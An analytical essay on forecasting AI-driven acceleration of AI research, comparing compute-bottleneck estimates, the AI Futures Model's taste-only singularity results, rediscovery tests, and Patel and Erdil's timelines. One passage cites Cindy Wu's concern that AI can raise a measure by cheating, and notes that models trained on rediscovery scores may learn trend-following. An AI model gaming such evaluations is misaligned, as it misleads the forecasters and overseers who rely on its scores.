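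People disagree about how tightly compute limits AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that progress would double if the staff worked about five times as fast. In the AI Futures Model, they would have to work about eight times as fast. Anthropic has claimed that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes, which would be a 40-fold gain if the observed gain is fourfold.

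These figures differ by a factor of eight, but in the bottleneck formula they correspond to values of s between 0.38 and 0.49, where s includes time spent waiting for experiments as well as for ideas. The limits would be between 2.1 and 2.7, far below what the AI Futures Project thinks possible. The formula gives lower limits because it omits better taste, which makes each experiment more valuable instead of making the staff faster.

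The AI Futures Project therefore asks whether improvements in taste alone, without more compute or better coding, could make progress faster and faster. As AI improves, each further doubling of the speed-up it gives to research takes more effort, because good ideas get harder to find. Better taste makes the effort more productive. In simplified form,

time for the next doubling / time for the last one = growth in effort needed / growth in productivity

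If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much effort as the last, and better taste makes research twice as productive, the ratio of effort to productivity is 0.75 and progress accelerates. If it makes research only 1.25 times as productive, the ratio is 1.2 and progress slows.

Those inputs are invented, but 1.2 is the AI Futures Project's median estimate of the ratio, with large uncertainty. The ratio is below 1 in 38% of the project's simulations, a result the group calls a taste-only singularity, and below 0.7 in 17%. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take 26 years at a ratio of 1.2 and just over three years at 0.7. Progress is faster in the full model because companies keep adding compute and because coding automation still helps a little.

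Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, working for the research organisation Forethought, also studied whether AI could keep speeding up its own development on a fixed supply of chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. According to the AI Futures Project, they base their estimate mainly on how quickly researchers have reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance. They adjust this upward because research also makes new abilities possible, and they express the gains as an equivalent number of extra workers. Better taste would count as extra workers in their model, so a test of taste couldn't change any one input directly.

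METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate taste from software engineering. It was partly a response to the AI Futures Model, which depends heavily on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Changing the one setting that controls whether this length grows faster than exponentially can move that model's date for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

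### Which inputs a rediscovery score could change

A rediscovery score has no bearing on that setting or on estimates of how many chips a company will have. It could inform the forecasting model's estimates of how good AI's research taste will be when coding automation arrives, and how fast that taste will improve as AI systems get more capable.

Both estimates currently rest on indirect evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, explains in the AI Futures Project's post that the forecasters choose a task length and guess what skill at selecting experiments goes with it. To estimate the rate of improvement, they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. Scores from successive models on surprising targets would be more direct evidence of skill at selecting experiments.

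Even a moderately different estimate could change the forecast. In the invented example, raising the productivity gain per doubling from 1.25 to just over 1.5 would turn slowing progress into accelerating progress.

However, similarity scores aren't in the units that the AI Futures Model uses. In that model, taste means how much value a researcher gets from each experiment, and the gap between a top researcher and a median one sets the scale. Converting a similarity score of 5.86 out of 10 to that scale would require giving the same test to median and top researchers and measuring how much value each group gets from an experiment. TasteVal's compute multiplier needs less conversion because it already compares how much computing time models and experts need.

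If a model's rediscovery score rises because the model has learned the field's habits, a forecaster who treats the rise as better research taste will predict an acceleration in research that doesn't happen. A flat score could lead a forecaster to predict too little acceleration, because a model with better taste might propose more sound ideas that the field never took up, and the score doesn't count those.

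Anthropic has tried to measure research taste in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company looked at difficult moments in research sessions and asked whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had. The article says Claude "matched the human's judgment" 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, which leaves unclear whether the figures count matches or better choices. If they count matches, Claude may only have become better at predicting what Anthropic's researchers do. If they count better choices, they are among the most useful numbers a forecaster could have, provided that whoever judged the choices was right about which were better.

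### Patel and Erdil on timing

Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

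In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an episode of Patel's podcast, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, who also took part, puts the chance of an explosion above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

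According to Erdil, the disagreement is about what happens when better AI has to work with a fixed supply of compute and real-world data. An explosion would require AI to keep finding much more efficient ways to use them, so that perhaps ten years of progress fits into six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that.

More hits on ordinary targets shouldn't change Patel's or Erdil's mind much. Patel already believes that AI can take obvious steps, and Erdil doubts how far such steps can go before the returns run out. A run of hits on surprising targets would matter more, because it would suggest that AI can supply the ideas that make new steps possible. Erdil could still reply that each of those ideas has to compete for the same chips.

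In his replies to critics, Patel proposes a rediscovery test as one measure of progress. It would measure how quickly an AI that has seen only data up to 1700 could work out general relativity. This is a much harder target than Hassabis's, since the AI would lack two centuries of work on electricity, light and curved geometry. The test would be a poor guide to progress over the next few years, because every system would probably score zero until one suddenly succeeded.

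Patel was answering Cindy Wu, who had objected that most of the work of building general AI is defining a good measure, one that AI can't raise by cheating. He points out that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. That is true for pre-training, but rediscovery scores illustrate Wu's point, because a company that trained its models to raise them could easily end up with models that are better at following trends.

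### From a past score to a forecast

All the targets in a rediscovery test are ideas that succeeded, so the test doesn't show how many experiments a system would waste on ideas that fail. Suppose a field tries 100 ideas and ten of them work. A trend-follower proposes 50 of the 100, including five that work. A system with good taste proposes only ten, also including five that work. Both have found half of the targets, so a test that counts only targets found would give them the same score. But the trend-follower needs ten experiments for each success and the other system needs two, so when compute limits the number of experiments, the second system makes progress five times as fast.

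The tests also give the AI a question or a list of papers. This help matters more for forecasts about new research directions than for forecasts about engineering, where the goal is often obvious, such as making training cheaper. The GPT-5 agent seldom found a paper's influential references when it had to search for them itself.

Scores for matching ideas also don't measure the ability to test them. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed at the testing stage, and so did Fable 5.1 in Epoch AI's test.

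The losses at each stage of research multiply. The combined system that Chen and colleagues built matched 36% of its targets. Suppose that without help it would choose a worthwhile question 40% of the time and test its idea properly half the time. Only about 7% of its projects would then succeed (0.36 × 0.4 × 0.5). A human team with a 60% chance of choosing a worthwhile question, a 20% chance of finding the right idea and an 80% chance of testing it properly would succeed in about 10% of its projects. The team would do better overall despite being much worse at finding the right idea, which is the only stage that the rediscovery test measures.

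Cost could reverse this comparison. If the system could run ten projects for the price of one human project, it would produce about seven times as many successes for the same money. The company would need enough chips to run them all, and someone would still have to work out which results were real.
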